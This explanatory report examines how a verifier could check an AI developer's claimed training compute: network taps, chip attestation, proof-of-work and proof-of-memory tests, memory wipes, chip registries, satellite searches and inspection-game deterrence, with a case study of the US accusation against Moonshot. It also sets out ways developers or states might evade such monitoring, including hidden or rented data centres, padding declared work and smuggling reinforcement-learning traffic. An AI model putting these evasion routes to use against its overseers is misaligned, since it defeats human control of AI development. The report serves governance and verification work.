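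When the verifier asks about a code, at least three small computer clusters inside the developer's data centre examine the traffic behind it. The developer trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. The clusters use different hardware and software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Each cluster rebuilds the requests from the recorded traffic, re-runs the computation and checks it against the agreed rules. A result leaves the building only if all the clusters agree, and it normally contains only hash codes.

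Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to check thoroughly. Cankaya proposes giving such a chip the inputs of a computation but never the developer's claimed result. A much simpler device that the verifier trusts then compares the chip's result with the claimed one. A corrupted chip has no access to the claimed result and so can't copy it, which means it can pass only by doing the calculation. Verifiers could use the same arrangement to re-run training steps.

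Cankaya also proposes an optional test of whether a particular server holds certain data in memory. The verifier requests a randomly chosen piece of the data and times the reply. Local memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server adds 1,000 to 2,000. If the requested data were part of a model's weights, a fast reply would show that the weights were in that server at that moment. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet demonstrated that a probe on the network can tell two servers apart in this way.

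The system should cost less than a tenth of the monitored hardware, ideally less than a hundredth, and use parts already on the market. Nobody has built it, and Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections. Mismatches will sometimes have innocent causes, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate them. The agreement also has to limit the number of faults allowed, because a dishonest verifier could cause them on purpose to pass on information, with each missing result conveying one bit.

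### Inside the chip or outside it

A mechanism inside the chip can record the weights themselves. It also travels with the chip, so a smuggled chip would keep taking snapshots in a building that inspectors have not found. However, nobody would see the hash codes until someone recovered the chip or the chip sent them to a server.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such a mechanism can be useful without being impossible to break, and distinguishes three kinds of opponent. Companies will mostly look for flaws in the firmware, which existing techniques can largely prevent. Well-funded groups outside government can buy tools that extract keys from a chip's power use or disrupt the chip with sudden changes of voltage. States have laboratories that can rewire individual circuits, but even they would find it impractical to do this to thousands of chips one by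 one. Ansari therefore asks only that tampering by states leave traces for inspectors to find.

The argument is weaker if a state can alter chips before they leave the factory, because one hidden change can then affect a whole production run. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of impurities in its silicon. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the sabotage was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

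Equipment outside the chip avoids the problem, because neither side has to trust the other's processors. It also works with chips already in use, and engineers can replace a recorder when they find a flaw. But someone has to guard the building, control entry, and search for hidden connections through radio waves or power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold such channels below about a thousand bits a second, but not to eliminate them. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years, although a short message could still get through.

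For an export office that trusts its own country's chipmaker, a mechanism inside the chip will probably be cheaper than external recorders. External recorders look more promising between rival states, because their remaining weaknesses are mostly in guarding and inspection, and both sides have more experience with those than with proving that a chip can be trusted. A verifier could also use both approaches, for instance by comparing a chip's snapshots with the traffic on the cables if it doubted the snapshots.

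### What is ready to use

In April 2026, Ansari used published research to rate 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware. The table shows the mechanisms most relevant to proving a training run.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection; rough monitoring of power use |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries; location checks by software; attestation with existing commercial technology |
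| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without working prototypes | Proof of training, including Shavit's snapshots; counters for operations inside the chip; attestation that can resist a state |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

Attestation appears twice because the existing technology protects customers who share a cloud computer but not a verifier whose opponent owns the chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published their proposal two months after Ansari's ratings, but it still depends on unsolved problems, so it gives no reason to raise the rating for proof of training. Ansari doesn't rate network taps. Most of their parts exist, but nobody has built a complete device, so they would probably be rated between near-term and research.

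Even physical inspection is ready only in its simpler forms. Ansari cites an assessment that the strictest kind, with short-notice visits, destructive hardware tests and continuous monitoring, is not yet feasible. Mechanisms inside the chip will take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that they will take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it will be another four years before enough chips contain them. If work had started in April 2026, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Until then, a verifier who wants evidence recorded outside the developer's control will have to rely mainly on inspectors and perhaps on network taps, which can cover only the data centres the verifier knows about.

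## Showing that no other compute was used

A true record of one training run contains no information about any other run, so a developer can't show from its model or its records that it used no other compute. To prove this, someone must count all the chips the developer could have used and account for how their time was used.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides this task into three parts. The verifier has to establish that the declared computations took place as described, that the declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that there are no undeclared data centres. If all three are true, there was no large secret run. A treaty would also require the declared work to obey its rules, but that is a separate question from whether other chips were used.

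The paper proposes six layers of evidence for these statements: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Ideally each layer could support every statement on its own, so that a violator would have to defeat all six. Within a single layer, a violator will look for the weakest check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the verifier would detect a false record 99 per cent of the time, secret work in a declared data centre 90 per cent of the time and a hidden data centre 30 per cent of the time. A violator who knew these rates would build a hidden data centre and face a 30 per cent risk of detection.

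Baker and colleagues deal only with large-scale computing (thousands of chips running for several months), partly because small violations can't be distinguished from measurement error. A developer could exploit this by doing half of a secret run in a declared data centre and half in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest halving the threshold for each check.

### An account of 10,000 chips

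Suppose a developer declares 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and inspectors confirm that the chips ran for 90 days. Chips do not reach their rated speed in training, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Engineers call the share they do reach utilisation. At 40 per cent, the chips performed

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵

operations, where 7,776,000 is the number of seconds in 90 days. The declared run, which the verifier has checked by re-running samples, accounts for 2.5 × 10²⁵. About a fifth of the work, or 6.1 × 10²⁴ operations, has no explanation. That is more than half of what DeepSeek needed for V4-Pro.

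The size of the gap depends on the 40 per cent, which is an estimate.

| Utilisation | Operations in 90 days | Not explained by the declared run |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | None |
| 35% | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 × 10²⁵ (8%) |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 × 10²⁵ (20%) |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ (36%) |

If an honest developer's software reached only 32 per cent utilisation, a verifier who assumed 40 per cent would find a fifth of the expected compute missing, even though all the chips had been used for declared work. A dishonest developer that reached 50 per cent could claim 32 and hide 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than V4-Pro's main training phase used. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90, depending on the job, hardware and software, although about 50 per cent is already common in training.

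They describe three ways to narrow the range. One is to count chip-hours and assume that the developer worked efficiently. The 10,000 chips ran for 21.6 million chip-hours, but the declared run needed only 13.9 million at 50 per cent utilisation, so the developer would have to explain the other 7.7 million. This limits how much compute a cheat could hide, but it also puts honest developers with slow software under suspicion. The verifier could help those developers speed up their software, though an American inspector would probably not be allowed to do this for a Chinese company.

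The verifier could also estimate the number of operations from electricity use, but the number per unit of energy varies with the number format, the amount of data the chip has to move, and the temperature. While training Llama 3, Meta noticed that its chips' output varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. Developers also often have chips recalculate intermediate results, because storing them would take too much memory. Training usually takes six operations per weight and token, including two for the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. Repeating that pass raises the total to eight, so the declared run could take 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations on the chips, which would more than explain the gap in the account. The verifier could limit or forbid such repetition, but that would make training much less efficient.

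The verifier can also check whether power use over time matches the pattern the declared job should produce. Baker and colleagues leave open whether a cheater could complete the job in fewer chip-hours and still imitate that pattern.

A developer with unexplained chip-hours can invent work to account for them. It might declare the same job twice, submit code full of pointless calculations that it never ran, or claim to have run a large model to get answers that it predicted with less compute. The verifier can look for duplicates and ask for intermediate results, but Baker and colleagues expect the pointless code to be the hardest of these to counter.

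If all known compute is accounted for, the checks on training records are also stronger, because a government would need hidden chips to use extra compute to forge a transcript.

### Work set by the verifier

A verifier can fill a chip's spare time with proof of work instead of estimating how that time was used. The verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip searches for a second number such that the hash of the two numbers together starts with, say, 40 zeros in binary. This takes about a trillion attempts on average, but the verifier can check the answer with one calculation. A chip that normally finds 600 solutions an hour would find only 480 if a fifth of its capacity went to another job. The standard deviation of the hourly count is about √600, or 24, so a shortfall of 120 would be obvious.

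However, the owner can interrupt a secret job when a test starts and resume it afterwards. An hour of puzzles a day would take up about 4 per cent of an operator's capacity, whether the operator is honest or not. To rule out secret work, the puzzles have to fill all the time that declared work does not. In the account above, that is a fifth of 90 days on 10,000 chips, which would use about 4.3 gigawatt-hours of electricity at one kilowatt per chip. If the chips are supposed to be idle, it is cheaper to switch them off and have inspectors or cameras confirm it. If a chip is slow because it is waiting for data, puzzles would compete with its declared job.

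A hash puzzle leaves the chip circuits that matter most for AI largely free for other work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) therefore combines such puzzles with large matrix multiplications, chains of steps that a chip can't do in parallel, and a test of whether data are in the chip's own memory. These tests don't need trusted firmware or the manufacturer's counters, but they provide statistical indicators, not proof.

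They also assume that the chip does the work itself. A hash puzzle has the same answer on any machine, and equipment built for mining cryptocurrency would solve it far faster than an AI chip. *notes on software based compute usage verification* describes a basic model in which the verifier chooses when to send questions and requires quick answers. It then adds an ordinary processor and a disk, because it is unrealistic to assume a lone chip when the owner can move data and calculations elsewhere.

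The declared work can itself serve as the proof. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay about clusters that are supposed only to answer users' requests, suggests re-running a sample of answers, measuring the chip time they take and comparing the total with the cluster's capacity. The re-running is almost the only burden on an honest operator. The essay's target is for declared work to explain more than 95 per cent of the computing, on the assumption that a developer may have about 5 per cent in hidden data centres anyway and would gain little from hiding a similar amount in declared ones. The 10,000-chip account is not nearly that precise, because an error of two percentage points in utilisation, 40 per cent instead of 38, changes the total by 5 per cent.

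### Memory with no room for a second model

A secret job also needs memory to hold its model. In a proof of memory, the verifier sends a seed, and the chips use it to generate random-looking data that fill all the memory the declared model does not need. The verifier then makes timed requests for random pieces of the data at unpredictable times, as in Cankaya's proposed memory test. Generating a piece takes a while, so only a chip that has stored it can answer quickly. The verifier can check each answer because it knows the seed.

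An honest operator loses the spare memory it would normally use to keep track of users' conversations. The test also has to be extremely precise. In the essay's example, a rack has 100 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or 19,200 gigabytes in total. A one-gigabyte model would take up 0.005 per cent of that. If the verifier could confirm only 99.99 per cent of the memory, 1.9 gigabytes would remain unconfirmed, enough to hold the model.

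Random requests can be precise enough. If 0.005 per cent of the data were missing, 60,000 requests would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap, by the sampling formula used for training segments. Establishing how much memory there is may be harder, because a rack also has disks and ordinary processors with their own memory, and the essay mentions memory that only the firmware can see.

Like a hash puzzle, a memory test fails if another machine can help. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols by which a device proves that it has erased its memory. Most earlier software-based protocols required the device to be cut off from all outside communication during the test. The paper proves that its protocols are secure even when the device has outside help, as long as its communication with the helper is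 relatively slow. Under that assumption the device can't fake the erasure, but chips in a data centre normally have very fast connections to one another, so the verifier would have to slow those connections first.

### Connections too slow for training

Slow connections also make training difficult. Chips that train one model together have to combine their corrections at every update, and the corrections are about as large as the model, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly receive and send text. A verifier can therefore restrict a cluster's connections so that the cluster can still serve users but cannot train efficiently with other clusters. This restriction doesn't help verify the cluster that did the declared training, but it could help DeepSeek show that its other chips did not take part.

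*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and very slow links to everything else. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the developer's code. The essay proposes removing the cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, and installing devices that limit each rack to 100 kilobytes a second. It estimates from Google's published traffic that a rack takes in about 20 kilobytes of text a second, so a text service could continue almost unaffected, but a service that produces video could not.

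At this speed, and with one byte per weight, a rack would need 33 days to send a single set of corrections for V4-Flash, which took about 420,000 updates to train. But developers can train with less communication. According to the essay, Google found that groups of chips can work separately and merge their results about 2,000 times less often with little loss of quality, and other work shows that compression can make the messages about 100 times smaller. If both methods worked fully for V4-Flash, it would need 210 exchanges of about eight hours each, or 69 days in total. There is little evidence that this would work for a model of that size, but the example shows how much a better algorithm could weaken the test.

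Reinforcement learning needs even less communication. Most of the computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which are ordinary inference. A developer could have its declared servers make the attempts while a hidden data centre with 5 per cent of the developer's compute picked out the most useful ones and calculated the updates. The servers would have to send out the attempts hidden among their normal answers. Existing prototypes for re-running answers tolerate about 1 per cent of unexplained output, and the essay argues that this could be enough, because training needs only the best few per cent of attempts. It therefore recommends reducing the unexplained share to below 0.01 per cent. Reproducing answers bit for bit, as Cankaya has done, could help to achieve this. It would also prevent a developer that had altered its software to do extra computation on a monitored server from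 passing off the differences in output as rounding errors.

### Wiping the memory

In this scheme the developer also has to keep sending updated weights back to the declared servers. At 100 kilobytes a second, a three-gigabyte model takes more than eight hours to arrive. The verifier can interrupt the transfer by regularly wiping the servers. In each wipe, the chips overwrite their memory with the verifier's random data, answer timed requests to prove they have done so, and then reload an approved model through a fast channel.

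The essay calls for a wipe every few minutes. Only 6 megabytes could arrive in one minute, and its author knows of no work that splits a model near the frontier into pieces that small and keeps its quality. But wiping current hardware takes much longer than a few minutes. In *Memory Wipes*, a post for the company Amodo Design, samdorey estimates about 24 hours for an Nvidia GB200 system, because writing to its disks is slow. Without the disks, the estimate is 43 minutes for one compute tray, the part that holds the chips. An operator willing to lose 5 per cent of its time to 43-minute wipes would do one roughly every 14 hours. Almost five gigabytes could arrive between wipes, which is enough for the whole three-gigabyte model.

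When the essay appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met any of its three thresholds: 95 per cent of computing explained, wipes every few minutes, or a leak below 0.01 per cent. Meeting one of them would probably slow secret training for at least a year, until developers found algorithms that needed less communication. In a later, more hopeful note, the author expected some prototypes within months. The author thought proof of memory and re-running would probably work, but did not mention wipes.

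### Data centres that nobody has declared

None of these tests works on a chip that the verifier does not know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI and concludes that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail as the computing needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can monitor chips in a known building of any size and, as a last resort, switch them off. New chips are also fairly easy to follow because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

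A registry could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a declared data centre, with random inspections until its owner destroys it. Chips already sold are harder to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to reduce the unexplained total to about a million, which would be a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it, and the large data centres that Epoch has catalogued contain only 15 per cent of the chips.

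The verifier can also look for the buildings. The table uses figures from Koopmanschap and Barten, except for the last column, which assumes 40 per cent utilisation, as in the account above.

| Size, in H100 chips | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
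| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those of a hospital | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 | 3.1 × 10²³ |

Satellite images work well for the largest of these. A data centre with 10,000 chips can fit into 2,000 square metres but needs as much cooling as a far larger building. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a tower on a small building stands out. A program Joshua Clymer wrote to search satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. These results come from one study, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

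A run like V4-Pro's is in the range where the program failed. At 40 per cent utilisation it would take about 3,100 H100s for 90 days, and they would draw roughly 3 megawatts. A developer could also spread the chips over several buildings. Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to let many small data centres function as one, so they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

Electricity records are a useful second source, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants also do this, so a steady load of 10 megawatts justifies a closer look but isn't evidence of AI. The verifier needs the electricity company's cooperation, and a developer that generates its own power won't appear in the company's records. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a developer tries hard to hide a data centre, even one with 10,000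 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out, although 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

People who work on a hidden training run may report it even if instruments miss it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. If only 20 people knew, it would fall to 18 per cent. A government could choose those 20 for their loyalty, and it will need fewer people as AI systems do more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues propose that many employees routinely visit an office that the verifier controls, so that an informant would not stand out. They also point out that hiding a data centre in an unusual way brings in more potential informants. For example, satellites would not detect an underwater data centre, but few companies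 know how to build one, and their employees could report it.

Intelligence agencies can search without the other side's permission. According to the essay on slowing AI training, past estimates of hidden military equipment, such as tanks and warheads, had a median error of 15 per cent. Chips should be easier to count, according to the same essay, but an agency probably could not tell whether China had moved 5 per cent of its computing to secret sites.

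*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a forum post summarising a proposed agreement between the United States and China, is more optimistic. According to the post, about 99 per cent of AI computing is in large data centres that governments could declare, and a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. Even if both claims are true, they may not help a developer prove that it used no other compute. One per cent of 20.2 million is about 200,000 chips, and V4-Pro would have needed only 3,100 of the kind in the example. A treaty can perhaps tolerate hidden chips if there are too few to compete with the declared projects, but a developer's claim that it used no other compute is false if even a small share of those chips helped train the model.

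### Chips rented abroad

Remote rental is harder to rule out than a hidden building because the chips do not need to be hidden. They may be registered and where they should be, but that does not show who used them. An inspector who accounted for every chip DeepSeek owned would learn nothing about chips it rented in Malaysia under another company's name.

Cloud companies could check their customers' identities and report large users, as banks do. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such checks, and only one would restrict access to clouds in countries outside the agreement. The main difficulty is those countries, which Baker and colleagues note could rent their chips to members. They suggest using export controls to concentrate AI hardware in cooperating countries. This is easier for chips not yet sold than for the hundreds of thousands already in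 Malaysia.

Even in a cooperating country, a developer could split its demand for compute among several data centres. The American rule of November 2026 sets a limit of about 750 H100s. Five data centres just below that limit could together supply enough compute for a run like V4-Pro's, if the developer could train one model across several sites, as Moonshot reportedly did for Kimi K3.

To prove that it rented no chips, DeepSeek would need help from companies that have no obligation to it. Every provider with a few hundred suitable chips would have to account for its chip-hours by customer, and someone would have to identify who was behind each customer. DeepSeek could instead open its bank records to an auditor. Renting 3,100 chips for 90 days at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost about $13 million, which the auditor would probably notice unless another company had paid.

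## What to conclude when evidence is missing or disputed

An audit of chips, rentals and bank records will nearly always leave something unexplained. The verifier then has to decide whether a gap or a failed test justifies a finding against the developer. It can err by accusing an honest developer or by clearing a violator, and the rules it follows will make one of these errors more likely than the other.

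### Silence and lost records

When a party fails to produce evidence, courts sometimes assume that it would have counted against them, which lawyers call an adverse inference. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them in court, so the judge told the jury to assume that they were the finest that would fit the setting. This was fair because everyone knew that the goldsmith had the stones and should have returned them.

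A verifier can reason in the same way if it knows that the developer had a record and a duty to keep it. Otherwise the developer may truly have nothing to show, as in Dye's model, or may have deleted old checkpoints to save storage.

For most AI models, neither condition holds today. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish weights. Their program searched each model's description, research paper and code for signs of the chips used in training, and passed unclear cases to a language model. They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models, and no sign of any chip for more than 40 per cent.

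The program can miss disclosures, for example by chip makers it did not track, so this figure may overstate how many developers are silent. But silence is not limited to companies with something to hide. According to Ríos and colleagues, Epoch AI lists training hardware for only 38 per cent of the closed models in its database of notable models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses which chips trained which model.

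Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of developers have broken a rule on chips, and that 40 per cent of compliant developers and 60 per cent of violators say nothing about their hardware. Silence is 1.5 times as likely from a violator, so it raises the probability of a violation from 1 per cent to only 1.5 per cent. If a law required disclosure, and only 2 per cent of compliant developers but still 60 per cent of violators said nothing, silence would raise the probability to 23 per cent. That would justify an inspection, but not yet a penalty. Some violators would submit forged records instead of staying silent, so the verifier would also have to test the records it received.

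A developer's failure to produce records can count heavily against it only if the verifier knows in advance which records exist. A law or a chip supplier's contract could require developers to publish cryptographic commitments to their seed, chip list and checkpoints during a run, and to keep the files for, say, five years. A commitment doesn't prevent deletion, but it shows that the developer had fixed a particular file by that date, so it can't later claim that it never kept one. An encrypted second copy with a third party would make accidental loss harder to believe. The verifier could also ask for a few committed files at random before anyone is under suspicion. If 5 per cent of the files were missing, 60 random requests would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap.

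A developer with a duty to keep records may still lose them through carelessness rather than concealment. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but lost. If the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and they cannot be restored or replaced, the court may order measures to repair the harm to the other side. It may presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. A treaty inspector could rarely prove that a foreign company had this intention. A treaty might therefore treat lost records as unfavourable unless the developer shows that the loss was accidental, even though this will sometimes be unfair.

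The verifier can at least limit the presumption to what the missing record would have shown. Suppose the developer with 10,000 chips in the earlier account lost its logs for one week. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips could have performed 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations that week, about a quarter of V4-Pro's main training phase. The verifier can count that amount as undeclared compute without treating the other twelve weeks as suspect.

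### Failed tests and false alarms

Even when a verifier has all the records, an honest run may fail a test. Suppose the verifier tests 10,000 runs, of which 1 per cent are in violation. The test detects 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest runs. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 runs in violation and 99 of the 9,900 honest runs, so 90 of the 189 flags, or 48 per cent, are correct.

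A flag is more likely to be right if the verifier had a reason to test that particular run. If earlier evidence had already made a violation as likely as not, the same flag would be right 99 per cent of the time.

Many innocent differences can make a computation look wrong. Ríos and colleagues cite tests by Epoch AI in which the model GLM-4.6 scored from about 0 to 85 per cent on the same set of science questions, depending on which company ran it. They attribute the gap to the companies' different set-ups, including their hardware. A verifier that compared only the answers might have concluded that some of the companies were running a different model.

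The next table lists checks that could separate the main causes when a re-run of training doesn't match the developer's record.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| A chip fault | Repeat the step on several other chips | The repeats agree with one another, and such mismatches are rare and scattered over many machines |
| An undeclared software change | Repeat the step with the software installed on that day | The mismatch disappears |
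| An error by the verifier | Have another team, with its own code, test the same step and a run known to be honest | The other team finds no mismatch, or the first team's test also fails on the honest run |
| A false record | All of the above | The mismatch remains, and mismatches cluster where they help the developer |

An agreement can set an allowance for chip faults. If a run of 100,000 steps contains 1,000 faulty ones, the most that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect, a sample of 300 steps should contain about three. Twelve or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 such samples, so finding that many would justify an investigation. But a forger whose chips caused only 100 faulty steps could fake another 900 without exceeding the expected 1,000.

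### Finding out who or what was at fault

The low-trust system described earlier, with network taps and several computers that check one another, mainly captures evidence. Its weakness may be attribution, or working out what caused a mismatch. A hash that doesn't match looks the same whether the cause was a secret run, a flipped bit or a bug in the inspector's software, so a violator can blame a malfunction. If the system runs a million checks a day and one in a million fails by accident, it will raise about 365 false alarms a year even if everyone complies, and an agreement that treated each one as a breach would not last long.

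Further tests can narrow the possibilities. In the example with 10,000 runs, suppose the verifier applies a second test to the 189 flagged runs, and this test has the same error rates as the first but errs independently of it. The second test flags 81 of the 90 violators and about one of the 99 honest runs, so a run that fails both tests has a 99 per cent probability of being in violation. However, the verifier now clears 19 of the 100 violators instead of 10.

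This works only if the tests err independently. Suppose half of the false alarms come from an unrecorded software update that the developer installed, and that this update makes honest runs fail both tests. About 50 honest runs then fail both, along with the 81 violators, so the probability that a run failing both tests is a violation is only 62 per cent. Adding more tests that react to the same update would not clear those 50 runs.

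Two pieces of evidence support each other less if the same error could affect both. A US presidential commission reported in 2005 that American intelligence had relied almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball, for its belief that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. He had made the story up, and his many reports could not confirm one another because they all came from him. Similarly, a verifier gains more from a power meter and one re-run of the training than from two re-runs with the same software, because a fault in the software doesn't affect the meter.

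### Making cheating a bad bet

Even if the verifier can't prove every violation, it may be able to make violations unprofitable. Suppose a developer gains B from a successful false claim and pays c_F to forge the evidence. If the verifier catches it, which happens with probability d, it loses the gain and pays a penalty L. Cheating then brings on average

(1 − d)B − dL − c_F

and compliance brings zero. Cheating stops paying when

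d > (B − c_F) / (B + L)

With B = 100, L = 200 and c_F = 10, the threshold is 90/300, or 30 per cent. The verifier can reach it with weak tests if the developer has to pass several. If six monthly checks each have an independent 6 per cent chance of catching the developer, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.94⁶, or 31 per cent.

*Inspection Games* (2002), a handbook chapter by Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, studies such contests between an inspector with limited resources and a party that may break the rules. One of its lessons is that the inspector should commit in advance to how often it will inspect. Suppose an inspection costs the verifier 2, always finds a violation if there is one, and then saves the verifier 50. If developers never cheated, the verifier would save money by not inspecting, and developers would then gain by cheating. Without a commitment,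 the only stable outcome is that developers cheat 2/50, or 4 per cent, of the time, just often enough to make inspections worth their cost. A higher penalty doesn't reduce this figure, because the verifier responds by inspecting less. If the verifier instead commits to an inspection rate above the threshold, developers do best to comply, but the verifier has to keep paying for inspections that it expects to find nothing.

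Cryptographers have used a similar idea to design more efficient protocols. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, considers parties that are willing to cheat but don't want to be caught. The protocols don't have to prevent all cheating, but they guarantee that the other parties will detect an attempt with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor. The definition also rules out false accusations, which is much harder to do when the evidence comes from meters and chips than when it comes from mathematics. In 2012 Gilad Asharov and Claudio Orlandi added a certificate that lets whoever catches a cheater prove it to outsiders. Without such proof, if a developer and a government accuse each other of lying, a third country can't tell which is right.

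The next table shows how the threshold changes when one assumption in the example changes.

| Situation | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| The example: B = 100, L = 200, c_F = 10 | 30% |
| The verifier also punishes one honest developer in ten by mistake | 37% |
| The developer keeps its gain even if the verifier catches it | 45% |
| The verifier imposes the penalty in only one detected case out of four | 60% |
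| There is no penalty beyond losing the gain | 90% |
| One success is decisive: B = 10,000 | 98% |

False alarms weaken deterrence because a developer that expects punishment anyway has less to lose by cheating. Late detection is a particular problem with AI models because a government can order a company to delete its weights but can't be sure that no copy remains. If the developer keeps a copy and the penalty is smaller than B − c_F, even certain detection will not deter it. The hardest case is a state that thinks one secret model would give it a lasting military advantage. There may be no sanction large enough to deter it, so the verifier would have to stop the training run rather than punish the state afterwards.

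The calculation also depends on what the developer believes about d, the chance of detection. A state can build copies of the verifier's equipment and practise on them in secret until it is confident that it can evade detection. The verifier may then think it has a 30 per cent chance of detecting the violation when the real figure is close to zero.

### The American accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July 2026, days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company on X of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He added that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". The Tribune's *Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3* quotes the post at length.

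Kratsios made three claims in his sentence about chips: that Moonshot acquired servers, in a place he did not name; that it had access to GB300s in Thailand, which could mean that it rented them; and that it probably used them for training, though he did not say that the model was K3. The Reuters report in The Standard, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, merged the first two claims, saying that Moonshot had acquired the servers and used them in Thailand. The difference matters because it was apparently lawful at the time to rent such chips abroad but not to buy them.

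Kratsios published no technical evidence, as Sing Tao Headline's *白宫：月之暗面Kimi K3窃取Anthropic技术、违规获取英伟达AI晶片* (2026) pointed out the next day. Fernholz writes that Kratsios cited US intelligence sources. A day before the post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the authorities were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Watermarks could support the claim about distillation if experts could examine them, but they are irrelevant to the claim about chips.

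The replies did not address the chips either. Moonshot had not responded publicly by 23 July, according to *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the comments "entirely unfounded", and AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who objected to politicising science and trade. 聯合新聞網's *美點名「月之暗面」竊取技術 指控「蒸餾」Anthropic資料* reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, had earlier denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its new design.

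A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked on X that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes the post along with experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless". The short gap is good evidence against the claim that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable's answers, but weaker evidence against the claim that those answers helped at a late stage, which takes much less time. The Standard also reports that the US government had withdrawn Fable about a month before K3's launch, so some users must have had access to it before July.

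In July, outsiders had little evidence beyond the claims of a government with an interest in the dispute. In November, Unemployment Labs found a trace of GB200 or GB300 chips in K3's starting weights. This supports the claim about the type of chip, and it comes from the published weights, not from the source of the American intelligence.

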